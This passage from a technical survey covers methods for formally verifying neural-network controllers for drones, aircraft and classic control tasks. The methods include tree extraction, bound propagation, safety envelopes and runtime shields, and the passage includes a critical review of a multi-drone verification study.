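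At each control step, the method passes the set down the tree. Suppose the set covers positions from 2.5 to 3.4 and the next test is whether the position is at most 3. The method cuts the set at 3, gives each part the action of its own branch, and follows both. If the whole set lies on one side, the method ignores the other branch. With 89 leaves and 30 control steps, repeated cutting could in theory produce 89³⁰ sets, about 3 × 10⁵⁸, but usually only one branch applies.

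The method can sometimes cover unlimited time as well. Once every new set lies within sets that it has already explored, nothing new can happen. Schilling and colleagues applied it to four systems, with trees copied from neural networks:

| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof establishes | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | It reaches the end of a corridor without leaving it | 84 s or 6.5 min |
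| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays within a set angle forever | 15 s or 40 s |
| Acrobot (two hinged rods that swing up) | 7 and 9 | The free end reaches a target height | 101 s and 113 s |
| Mountain Car | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s or 16 s |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower is an average over ten runs and the higher comes from Schilling and colleagues' discussion of the same system. They don't explain the difference.

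The drone case comes closest to a direct comparison between a tree and a network. Schilling and colleagues copied their tree from a network that Ivanov and colleagues had already verified. Ivanov's group had to divide the starting set into 16 parts, each taking 10 to 59 minutes, while the proof for the tree covered the whole set at once. But the two results come from different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

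Trees also add a difficulty because they can push two neighbouring states in opposite directions. A network's action usually changes gradually from one state to the next, so neighbouring states stay together and one enclosure can hold them. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of nodes in a tree matters less than how often a set of states straddles the boundary between leaves. They could not verify a controller for a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down, and their program cannot handle oblique trees because it accepts only tests on a single variable.

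### Proving properties of the network directly

Early tools for verifying networks could handle only about 20 hidden units, according to Tran and Xiang. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, then became the standard test. It uses 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of turning advice. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. A typical property to verify is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

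The first attempts to check ten such properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Tools in VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, now get 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This limit keeps the total within six hours, but does not by itself show how many checks succeed.

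The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which relies on bound propagation. The idea is to calculate limits on a network's output from limits on its input, layer by layer. Take a tiny network that computes

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit can output at most 1, so simple addition limits $y$ to 2. That is true but loose, because the two units are never both on. A better method bounds each unit by a straight line:

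$$\max(0,x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

When the two lines are added, $x$ cancels and the limit is exactly 1. If a bound is still too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the input range, or treats a unit's on and off cases separately, and bounds each part again. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the result and processes many parts at once on a graphics processor.

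The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from one with a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, but the tools could not necessarily settle every question about them. ACAS Xu's networks have about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, so a tool can divide their input space finely. This is not practical for an image with thousands of pixels. Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the next competition would be held in Lisbon in July 2026.

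Verification tools can also be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues describe scoring rules that give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Two of the benchmarks contain only problems with known answers, to expose faulty tools. A proof about a tree also depends on its solver being correct, although a simpler calculation leaves less room for error.

### Networks in the closed loop

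Even if every ACAS Xu property held, two aircraft might not stay apart, because each property covers one piece of advice and not the resulting flight. ARCH-COMP, another annual event, tests tools on complete closed loops. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four tools on twelve tasks. One task is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine small networks and selects one based on the previous advice.

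In this task, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below and will be directly above or below in 25 seconds. The pilot is already descending. The difference in altitude has to stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. The pilot may respond to most advice more or less strongly, so there can be tens of thousands of sequences of responses over ten seconds. The tools checked only two fixed responses, a middling one and the worst one.

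| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middling response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

Most of these results took a fraction of a second. No network could have avoided the violations in the last two rows. At 25.5 feet per second, the aircraft loses 51 feet in two seconds, and the strongest climb that the task permits recovers only about 21.5 feet. An initial gap of 129 feet therefore shrinks to at most about 99.5 feet, whatever the advice. The aircraft are still 23 seconds apart horizontally, so this is not a collision. A solver doesn't check whether the property itself makes sense, so people have to do that for both trees and networks.

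Other tasks show what sizes of network the tools can handle in the closed loop. The times below are for successful proofs.

| Task | Hidden units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead for 5 s | 5 layers of 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steer a simple car to a target | 1 layer of 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Bring a drone to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
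| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The robot navigation results suggest that engineers who want a verifiable controller may be able to train a network for that instead of extracting rules from it. Two networks of the same size do the same task, but one learned from whole sets of states and the other from single points. CORA verified the first about 180 times faster.

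No controller in the competition has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded better results than the year before, with speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026 the tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, though JuliaReach became faster on several of them.

Cart-pole remains hard in this setting. A proof must show that the pole and cart settle within 0.001 of their target values by the eighth second and stay there for two more. That takes 500 control steps, each of which can loosen the enclosure. Only CORA produced a proof. It took 227 seconds and covered 40% of each variable's starting range, or under 3% of the original set of starting states. Schilling and colleagues' proof for a five-node cart-pole tree covers unlimited time. Their property is much weaker, since the pole only has to stay within a set angle,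 but the contrast suggests that small trees can still be easier to verify over long runs.

### Writing the rules first

All of these methods start from a finished controller. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start instead from an envelope, a set of rules for which actions are allowed in each state. They prove that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe, and then prove that the network obeys it.

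A braking car illustrates the idea. Suppose that the car is $d$ metres from an obstacle at $v$ metres per second, can brake at up to 5 m/s², and chooses a new acceleration $a$ once per second. The envelope permits $a$ only if the car could still stop in time after that second:

$$\frac{(v+a)^2}{10} \le d - v - \frac{a}{2}$$

The left side is the braking distance at the new speed, and the right side is the remaining distance. At 20 metres per second and 45 metres from the obstacle, an acceleration of −4 gives 25.6 ≤ 27, so the envelope permits it. An acceleration of −3 gives 28.9 ≤ 26.5, which is false, so the envelope rules it out.

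Full braking is always permissible if the car can stop at all, and every permissible action leaves a car that can still stop. So a car that obeys the rule never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. (A complete rule would also have to cover a car that comes to rest partway through the second.)

The remaining task is to check whether the network chooses a permissible acceleration in every state from which the car can still stop. Because this check concerns single decisions, tools for single networks can address it without following sets of states through hundreds of steps. The guarantee has no time limit and applies to the network itself. The network also doesn't need to resemble the rules, since the envelope in the example permits braking at either 4 or 5 metres per second squared.

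The permissible range depends on the state, which is a practical obstacle because the standard format for verification questions keeps conditions on inputs and outputs separate. Arjomandbigdeli and Bak, who contributed a task to VNN-COMP, got around this by adding a connection that carries the network's inputs through to its output. Their network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the tools must show that its output stays within a band around a set of simple linear formulas. The squares in the braking rule are a further complication. An engineer could replace the rule with slightly stricter linear conditions or use a tool that handles polynomials.

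If the check fails, the car may still be safe, because it might never reach the states where the network breaks the rule. The engineer can narrow the conditions of use, retrain the network or add a shield that enforces the rule.

Designers can also build the rule into the network. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, add a final layer that leaves the action alone if it satisfies the safety conditions and otherwise replaces it with a nearby action that does. The guarantee holds whatever the network learns, so designers don't need to verify each trained network. It depends on an accurate model of the physics and on safety conditions that can always be met, and Zhao and colleagues assume both are given. For complicated machines, finding such conditions may be the hardest part, as may finding the envelope.

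### When the detour still pays

If the tree itself will control the machine, verifying the tree directly verifies the controller. A small tree that performs well enough is then an attractive choice, partly because it is easy to repair. The extra node in the Pong tree changed the action in only one region, whereas retraining a network to remove a fault can alter its behaviour anywhere.

If the network will be in control and the property concerns single decisions, as with ACAS Xu, it makes more sense to verify the network directly. A proof about a rule-based copy applies to the network only if the copy is close enough to it, and showing that is often no easier than proving the original property on the network.

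When the network stays in control, rules help most with proving safety over long runs. The proof can use the rules to reason about behavior over time, so the network only has to pass a check on single decisions. An envelope usually suits this better than an extracted tree because it only has to contain the network's decisions, whereas a tree has to match them closely. But someone has to know the system well enough to write the envelope, and extraction remains an option when nobody does.

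Neither verifying extracted rules nor verifying the network directly is ready for large systems. VIPER's tree for Half Cheetah is far larger than any tree that Schilling and colleagues verified, and the closed-loop tools for networks handle networks of up to about a thousand units. If the controller depends on cameras, a proof also needs a mathematical description of the images the cameras will produce, which extracting rules does not provide.

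## When does a proof about the rules hold for the network?

The proof that the repaired Pong tree never loses does not cover the network the tree came from. The network did not have the tree's earlier fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in it.

A counterexample is easy to check on the network because it takes only one run from the starting state where the tree loses. Carrying over a proof is harder because it requires accounting for every state in which the two controllers might differ.

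### What a disagreement rate implies

In the previous section's example, the tree moves the cart 0.3 to the left when its position is above 0 and 0.3 to the right otherwise, so the cart provably never leaves the track between −1 and 1. A network could do the same everywhere except between 0.95 and 0.96, where it moves the cart right. A cart that starts there leaves the track at once. If starting positions are spread evenly over the track, the network fails in 0.5% of runs.

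This would be hard to detect from the agreement rate. After the first step the cart stays between −0.7 and 0.7, so in a run of 200 steps the controllers can disagree only at the start. Across all steps of all runs, they agree 99.9975% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Start both controllers in the same state, with the same random disturbances. Their runs are identical until the first step at which they choose different actions, so the network can fail in a run where the tree succeeds only if such a step occurs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of disagreement per step, averaged over a run of $H$ steps. The chance of at least one disagreement in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $H\varepsilon$. Therefore

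$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

where each $p$ is a probability of failure. For the cart, the right side is 0 + 200 × 0.000025 = 0.005, exactly the network's failure rate. So $\varepsilon$ alone cannot support a tighter bound that holds in every case. (Unlike the bound for plain imitation, this one does not grow with the square of the run's length, because a failure counts only once.)

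Even so, the bound is useful only when disagreements are very rare. With 97.9% agreement, $\varepsilon$ = 0.021, so the bound on the added risk over 200 steps is 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee an added risk below 1%, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.00005, or one disagreement in 20,000 decisions. A controller that acts 50 times a second completes 200 steps in four seconds. Over an hour, the limit would be one disagreement in 18 million decisions, and establishing a rate that low takes an enormous number of samples.

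The bound also gives the network a weaker guarantee than the tree has. The tree's proof covers every starting position on the track, but the network's guarantee is only a probability, and it holds only for the distribution of starting positions used to measure $\varepsilon$. If every run began between 0.95 and 0.96, for example, the network would always fail.

### A team of drones, verified through trees

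Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal encountered this problem in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), probably the most complete attempt so far to verify a team of neural controllers through decision trees extracted from them. In their main test, five simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within 8 cells. The networks learned both how to move and which messages to send.

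Each network receives 14 numbers describing the drone's position, its velocity and what it senses nearby. Trees that used only these numbers agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 further quantities for the trees to test, in three groups:

| Quantities available to the tree | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| The 14 raw numbers | 78.2% |
| Plus 15 on space, such as the distance to the nearest target | 89.4% |
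| Plus 20 on communication, such as how many drones are in range | 94.7% |
| Plus 15 on the task, such as the time remaining | 97.9% |

The improvement is large because an ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time. It needs many tests on coordinates to approximate "the target is within three cells", but only one test if the distance is available.

Agreement also depended on how the networks communicated. Two other kinds of network exchanged continuous signals instead of a fixed set of messages. They did the task about as well, but the trees extracted from them agreed with them only 86.3% and 84.7% of the time. An engineer who expects to extract rules later may want to consider this when choosing the network's design.

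The main trees are up to 15 levels deep and have about 1,800 internal nodes per drone. Nobody could understand five of these at once. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts, of 8 to 15 nodes each, that lead to collision-prone leaves.

### What the model checker actually checked

They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a system with finitely many states. The model differs from the trees in two important ways.

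First, it adds randomness at the leaves. If the network took the leaf's action in 94% of the test samples that reached the leaf, the model takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks another at random. This is meant to represent the network's disagreements with the tree, which are not random. Suppose the network departs from a leaf's action only when the drone is in one corner of the grid. The real drone takes a different action every time it is in that corner, while the modelled drone usually follows the tree there and only occasionally takes another action. If the network's action is dangerous, the model will understate the risk in that corner and overstate it elsewhere.

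Second, the model follows only two drones at a time, because all five together have far too many joint states. It replaces the other drones with random processes whose behaviour Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They grouped situations into 48 types by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, with a median of 87 samples per type. PRISM calculates the chance of a collision for each of the ten pairs. Summing these chances is a valid way to get an upper limit for the team, but the chances themselves are estimates.

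The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. It covered 18 properties: five on safety, six on making progress and seven on cooperation. The model met 16, including all five on safety. The chance of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The model failed the requirements for capturing everything within 200 steps (43.8%, where 50% was required) and for drones taking on distinct roles (68.8%, against 75%).

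Two of the results on progress seem to contradict each other. The model met a property that requires the drones to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70% or more. But there are only three targets, and the reported probability of capturing all of them over the same 200 steps is 43.8%. Either the formal definitions differ in a way that the published formulas don't show, or one of the results is wrong.

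### What the proof adds to a simulation

Farooq and Iqbal state the same bound as above, $p + H\varepsilon$, calculate the 4.2 and call the result "vacuous". The problem is slightly worse than that, because they measured agreement for each drone separately. The team behaves like its trees only until one drone chooses a different action from its tree, and the five drones make 1,000 decisions in a run. The bound for the team is therefore 5 × 4.2 = 21, and an added risk below 1% would require $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.00001.

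The bound is still too high if we count only the disagreements that occurred with another drone within two cells, which were 7% of the total. For one drone, it would be 200 × 0.021 × 0.07, or about 0.29, which is 29 times the permitted risk. This count could also leave out dangerous disagreements, because a different move made at a safe distance can bring two drones together several steps later.

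So they tested the networks directly, in 10,000 simulated runs:

| Event during a run | Required | Tree model | Networks | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| All drones keep their minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
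| The team captures all targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| Drones capture a target together | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The safety figures are close, which is evidence that the trees resemble the networks in the respects that matter for collisions. The networks did better than the model in all six rows, so the model's estimates were conservative, but nothing in the method guarantees this for other networks. Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety differences all lie within the 95% margins, but each difference is larger than the margin printed next to it, though only slightly for collisions. The comparison also leaves out 12 of the 18 properties, including two of the five on safety.

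The networks collided in 0.2% of simulation runs, give or take 0.09 percentage points, so their collision rate is very probably below 0.3% and well inside the 1% limit. This conclusion is about the networks themselves and doesn't depend on any tree. If the networks will be the controllers in flight, the model's figure of 0.3% adds almost nothing to it.

Calculation could be more useful than simulation for very rare events. To confirm that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, an engineer would need to simulate millions of runs, whereas a model checker can calculate the probability in the model directly. But the collision rates of the model and the networks already differ by 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand times larger than one in a million, so a result of one in a million for the model would not show that the networks fail that rarely.

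The trees are still useful for finding faults. Farooq and Iqbal examined the tests that lead to role-related decisions and traced the weak specialisation to how the trees decide: they react to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, and nothing in them represents an assigned role. They also propose rerunning the check for other starting positions, such as drones that start close together, without extracting new trees. That is quick, but the trees learned from runs in which the drones started evenly spread, so someone would first have to measure how well they match the networks when the drones start close together.

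Even if the trees flew in place of the networks, the estimated behaviour of the other drones would remain a weak point.

### The one per cent limit

Farooq and Iqbal's error estimate also undermines the claim that the collision risk stays below 1%. When they halved the data used to estimate the other drones' behaviour, the collision figure moved by 0.08 points. They treat this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, which gives 1.68 points. Adding that to the 0.41% figure for seven drones gives 2.09%, more than twice the limit, although they write that the total remains well below 1%.

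On a more charitable reading, the 0.08 points seem to be the change in the whole team's figure. If so, multiplying by 21 was unnecessary, and the total would be about 0.5%. But a shift in one test does not put a limit on the error, so neither calculation gives a guaranteed figure. There is a similar slip for ten drones, where the paper describes an estimated 1.35% as approaching the 1% threshold.

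They suggest a stricter method that replaces each estimated probability in the model with a 99% confidence interval. They expect this to raise the upper bound on collisions for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The method would account for the small number of samples, but not for systematic behaviour hidden by averaging within each of the 48 situation types.

The origin of the 1% limit is doubtful. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to the 1983 edition of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, which they say requires the probability of loss of separation in drone operations to be less than 1%. The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983) states that its purpose is to alert pilots to the hazards of mid-air collisions and to the need for better education, procedures and scanning. The later edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), sets no limit on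 the probability of a collision or of a loss of separation. Its advice on drones is to watch out for them, and the FAA states that the circular is not mandatory.

The drones also do not meet the rule as quoted, which concerns loss of separation, because the networks lost their minimum separation in 2.2% of runs. The property that the model checker tested allows 5%, and the 1% limit is applied only to actual collisions. That limit is lax for collisions, since a fleet flying 100 missions a day could have one every day and still comply.

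### Converting the network exactly

A proof about the tree also holds for the network if the two give the same output for every input. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build such trees for networks of ReLU units that score each action and choose the one with the highest score. The method builds the tree from the network's weights and needs no samples.

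Their example is a network with one hidden unit, which outputs $z = \max(0, x_1)$, where $x_1$ is one of two inputs. The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and $z$. If $x_1$ is zero or less, the unit is off, the third score is 0, and the first action wins. If $x_1$ is positive, the third score is $x_1$, so the third action wins once $x_1$ exceeds 0.001. The resulting tree is:

```
Is x1 greater than 0?
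   no  -> action 1
   yes -> is x1 greater than 0.001?
             no  -> action 1
             yes -> action 3
```

For larger networks, the algorithm starts with all possible inputs and looks for the first hidden unit that is on for some of them and off for others. It cuts the inputs where that unit switches and repeats the search on each side. Once every unit is either on or off throughout a region, each action's score is a linear formula there, and the algorithm cuts wherever the highest-scoring action changes. It makes a leaf when one action scores highest throughout a region. Before each cut, the algorithm solves a small optimisation problem to check whether both sides contain any inputs, so it never creates branches that no input can reach.

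Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input. So $\varepsilon$ is zero, and anything proved about the tree holds for the network, however long the run. (The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A real network rounds its sums, so very close to a boundary it might still choose differently.)

The price is size. The first test in the example is unnecessary, because the second gives the same answer without it. The algorithm cuts wherever a unit switches on, whether or not the action changes there. For a network with $n$ inputs, $k$ actions and $w_l$ units in hidden layer $l$, the number of leaves is at most

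$$2^{k-1}\prod_{l}\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{w_l}{j}$$

The sum is the largest number of regions that $w_l$ flat cuts can make in a space with $n$ dimensions. For example, three straight lines divide a sheet of paper into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces. Each additional layer can divide every existing region again, so the sums are multiplied together.

The cart-pole network described at the start, with 4 inputs, 64 hidden units and 2 actions, could need up to 1,358,242 leaves. That is far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ combinations of units that are on and off, but the hand-written rule that does the same job has only two leaves. A second layer of 64 units raises the limit to about 9 × 10¹¹. With 17 inputs instead of four, even a single layer could produce more than 10¹⁵ regions. These are upper limits, and real trees are often much smaller, but their size grows moderately as layers become wider and very rapidly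 as inputs and layers are added.

Chang and colleagues used small networks, such as one for Mountain Car with two layers of 32 units and others for cart-pole with one or two layers of 8. Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. To cover 200 steps of Mountain Car and 25 of cart-pole, the solver enclosed the reachable states in a box every step or two, which can make the result overly conservative.

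Without the boxes, the solver could not handle long runs with either kind of controller. With the network, which had only one hidden unit, it ran for more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) on any Mountain Car run longer than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it reached 64 steps. On cart-pole, it did not get beyond ten steps with any controller of either kind. Most of the difficulty evidently comes from following the physics over many steps, and a simpler description of the controller does little to reduce it.

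The speed-ups also come from a solver the researchers built themselves, and they leave a thorough comparison with the leading verification tools to future work. It is still unclear whether converting a network first works better than giving it directly to a tool like α,β-CROWN.

An exact tree is not much use as an explanation, because it may have thousands of tests, each on a weighted sum of all the inputs. Chang and colleagues propose to keep the network in control and use the tree only for verification. A proof about the tree also holds for the network because the two compute the same function.

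### Surrogates with a proven margin of error

For controllers that output a force or a steering angle, a proof doesn't require the surrogate to match the network exactly. Engineers can already show that a vehicle stays safe in gusts up to a given strength, without knowing when the gusts will come. They can treat the difference between surrogate and network the same way, as a disturbance of limited size.

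Suppose that a network $f$ moves a cart by $f(x)$ at each step, where $x$ is its position, and that someone has proved that $f(x)$ is within 0.1 of the simple rule $-0.5x$ for every $x$ between −1 and 1. The next position is then

$$x' = x + f(x) = 0.5x + w \qquad\text{with}\quad |w| \le 0.1$$

A cart that starts between −1 and 1 is between −0.6 and 0.6 after one step, so the track is an invariant and the cart never leaves it. The proof uses only the rule and the margin, but it also holds for the network. It holds even if the two controllers never output the same number, in which case their agreement rate would be zero and the bound $H\varepsilon$ would be useless.

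If the proven margin were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the next position could be as far out as 1.1 and the proof would fail, though the network might still be safe. Errors fade in this example because the physics halves the distance from the centre at each step. If each step instead multiplied any deviation by 1.1, errors of 0.001 per step could add up to more than 1 after 50 steps.

Proving the margin is the hard part. One way is to compare the two controllers on a grid and use a limit on how fast their outputs can change. If the grid points are 0.01 apart, every position is within 0.005 of one. If the gap between rule and network also changes by at most 5.5 per unit of $x$, the gap anywhere is at most 0.0275 larger than the largest gap on the grid. This takes 201 points with one variable and about 1.6 billion with four variables at the same spacing.

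Practical tools avoid some of this work by using small regions. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) fit a polynomial to the network's outputs over only the states the system can currently occupy. They calculate a guaranteed limit on the error, use both to work out which states can come next, and then fit a new polynomial over those states. ReachNN (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses Bernstein polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function, so it also handles networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

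Both methods work best when the set of possible states stays small. If the set spreads out, a single polynomial approximates the network poorly across it, so the error bound grows and the next set is even larger. The tool can split the set, but then it has more pieces to track. Bernstein polynomials also become unwieldy with many variables. With degree 3 in each variable, a polynomial has 16 coefficients for two variables, 256 for four, and 17 billion for Half Cheetah's 17.

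These polynomials are not meant for people to read, although the first paper's title mentions "rule inference". Each one describes the network in a small region for one step, and the tool then discards it, so a proof over 500 steps would use at least 500 of them.

For a single readable set of rules like ORCAID's, more sampling or better fitting cannot bring the proven margin below a certain size. The rules' output jumps at the boundary between two regions, while an ordinary network's output changes continuously, so at the boundary the network must differ from the rules on one side or the other by at least half the jump. The four-rule Pendulum controller shown earlier jumps from a torque of about 1.25 to 0.21 at one such point, so no margin below 0.52 can be proved for it there. That is about a quarter of the motor's maximum torque of 2 in the standard version of the task. Rules that join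 smoothly at their boundaries would avoid the problem, but they would be harder to fit.

When the actions are separate choices, such as left and right, a similar argument works if someone can prove where the tree and the network disagree. Suppose that the cart's tree switches direction at 0 and a network switches somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. A verifier can allow either action inside that band. At worst, the cart moves from 0.1 to 0.4 or from −0.1 to −0.4, which is still well inside the track, so the proof also covers the network. This works because the band is narrow and far from the ends of the track. The drones are a much harder case, because 68% of the disagreements between their trees and networks occurred where at least three other drones were in range. A verifier that allowed any move there would probably find collisions that neither controller would cause.

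## Can verified rules guard the network while it runs?

Verified rules can keep the machine safe if they run alongside the network, even though a proof about the rules doesn't cover the network. At each step, the network proposes an action, and a monitor uses a model of the physics to predict the next state. If that state lies inside an invariant proved for the rules, the machine carries out the network's action. Otherwise it carries out the rules' action, which provably keeps the state inside the invariant.

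The cart from the previous section runs on a track from −1 to 1, and the rule $-0.5x$ halves its distance from the centre. Suppose the cart is at 0.9 and the network outputs a move of 0.15 to the right. The predicted position, 1.05, is off the track, so the monitor substitutes the rule's move of 0.45 to the left. If the network outputs a move of only 0.05 to the right, the predicted position is 0.95 and the monitor allows the move, although the rule would have moved the cart left.

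The monitor only checks that the rule can keep the cart on the track from the next state. It doesn't compare the network's action with the rule's, so it would work even for a network with random weights. A network that always moved the cart from $x$ to $-0.9x$ would disagree with the rule everywhere except at the centre, yet the monitor would never intervene. Poor imitation reduces performance only when the invariant excludes states that the network would have used well.

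### From Simplex to shields

This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverifiable high-performance controller with a simple, verified one and uses a monitor to switch between them. Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

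Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. His example is a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. A small verified component stops the program from adding, deleting or changing items, and checks that the finished list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct. This works because checking that one list is in order is much easier than proving that a program sorts every list.

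Sha also describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747 rather than copied from the normal one. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the safe controller in a Simplex system has to maintain or recover safety, but needn't do everything the advanced one does.

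*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield is built from a written safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, so it doesn't depend on the network. An algorithm treats control as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the controller can always avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. The shield then forbids any action that leads out of those states. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to slow down well before the edge, while it can still avoid going over. The shield can either give the network a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the network's choice afterwards, and it works during training as well as in use.

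The method needs a model with finitely many states, which makes it difficult to use on physical systems. If the model is coarse, the shield forbids too much, but a fine model has too many states to analyse.

### Extracting a guard for a pendulum

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the finite model by extracting the guard from the network. Their main example is an inverted pendulum, whose state consists of its angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. The pendulum starts with $\eta$ between −20° and 20° and $\omega$ between −20° and 20° per second. A state is unsafe if $\eta$ reaches ±90° or $\omega$ reaches ±90° per second.

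Zhu and colleagues first chose the form of the rule, $\theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$, and set both numbers to zero. The rule controlled a simulated pendulum, and a random search adjusted the two numbers to bring its actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for every unsafe state. As in DAgger, the comparison used the states to which the rule itself led. The result was

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

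For a pendulum leaning 0.1 radians to the right and moving right at 0.2 radians per second, the action is −1.205 − 1.174 = −2.38, a push to the left.

The next step was to find an invariant for the pendulum under this rule. Zhu and colleagues looked for a barrier function $E$, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} E(s) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } s\\ E(s) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state } s\\ E(s') &\le E(s) && \text{whenever the rule takes the system from } s \text{ to } s' \end{aligned}$$

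Every run starts with $E \le 0$, and $E$ never rises, so no run can reach an unsafe state, where $E$ is positive. The states with $E \le 0$ therefore form an invariant.

For the cart, suppose every run starts within 0.8 of the centre. Then $E(x) = x^2 - 1$ works. It is positive beyond the ends of the track and at most −0.36 at the start. Each step changes it by $(0.5x)^2 - x^2 = -0.75x^2$, which is never positive. For the pendulum, $E$ was a polynomial of degree 4, and a solver found its 15 coefficients. The invariant was much smaller than the 90° limits allow, but the network never drove the pendulum out of it in simulation.

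### When one rule is not enough

With tighter limits, a single linear rule may not be provably safe from every start. Zhu and colleagues then use a loop:

```
while some starting state is not covered:
    pick an uncovered starting state; begin with a large region around it
    repeat:
        fit a rule to the network for starts in this region
        look for a barrier function for that rule
        if there is one:  keep the rule and its invariant; leave this loop
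        otherwise:        halve the size of the region
```

Each uncovered starting state is a counterexample to the claim that the guard is complete. The rules may still be safe from that state, because the search for a barrier function can fail even when a rule is safe. The loop may also never finish, since the regions can keep shrinking.

When Zhu and colleagues lowered the limit on the pendulum's angle to 23°, the loop produced three rules:

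| Rule | Action | $E$ at 20° to the right, at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-17.28\eta - 10.09\omega$ | 472 |
| 2 | $-17.34\eta - 10.74\omega$ | 39 |
| 3 | $-25.79\eta - 16.25\omega$ | −97 |

The last column comes from putting 0.349 radians into the published polynomials. Only the third value is negative, so only the third rule is proved safe from that position. That rule gives an action of −9.0, whereas the first would give −6.0. Each polynomial has 13 terms, so few people could tell by reading them which rule applies. This is acceptable in a guard, because only a computer has to evaluate the conditions.

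While the pendulum is running, the monitor computes the state the network's action would lead to and checks whether at least one of the three polynomials is zero or negative there. If all three are positive, the guard instead applies the rule whose invariant contains the current state.

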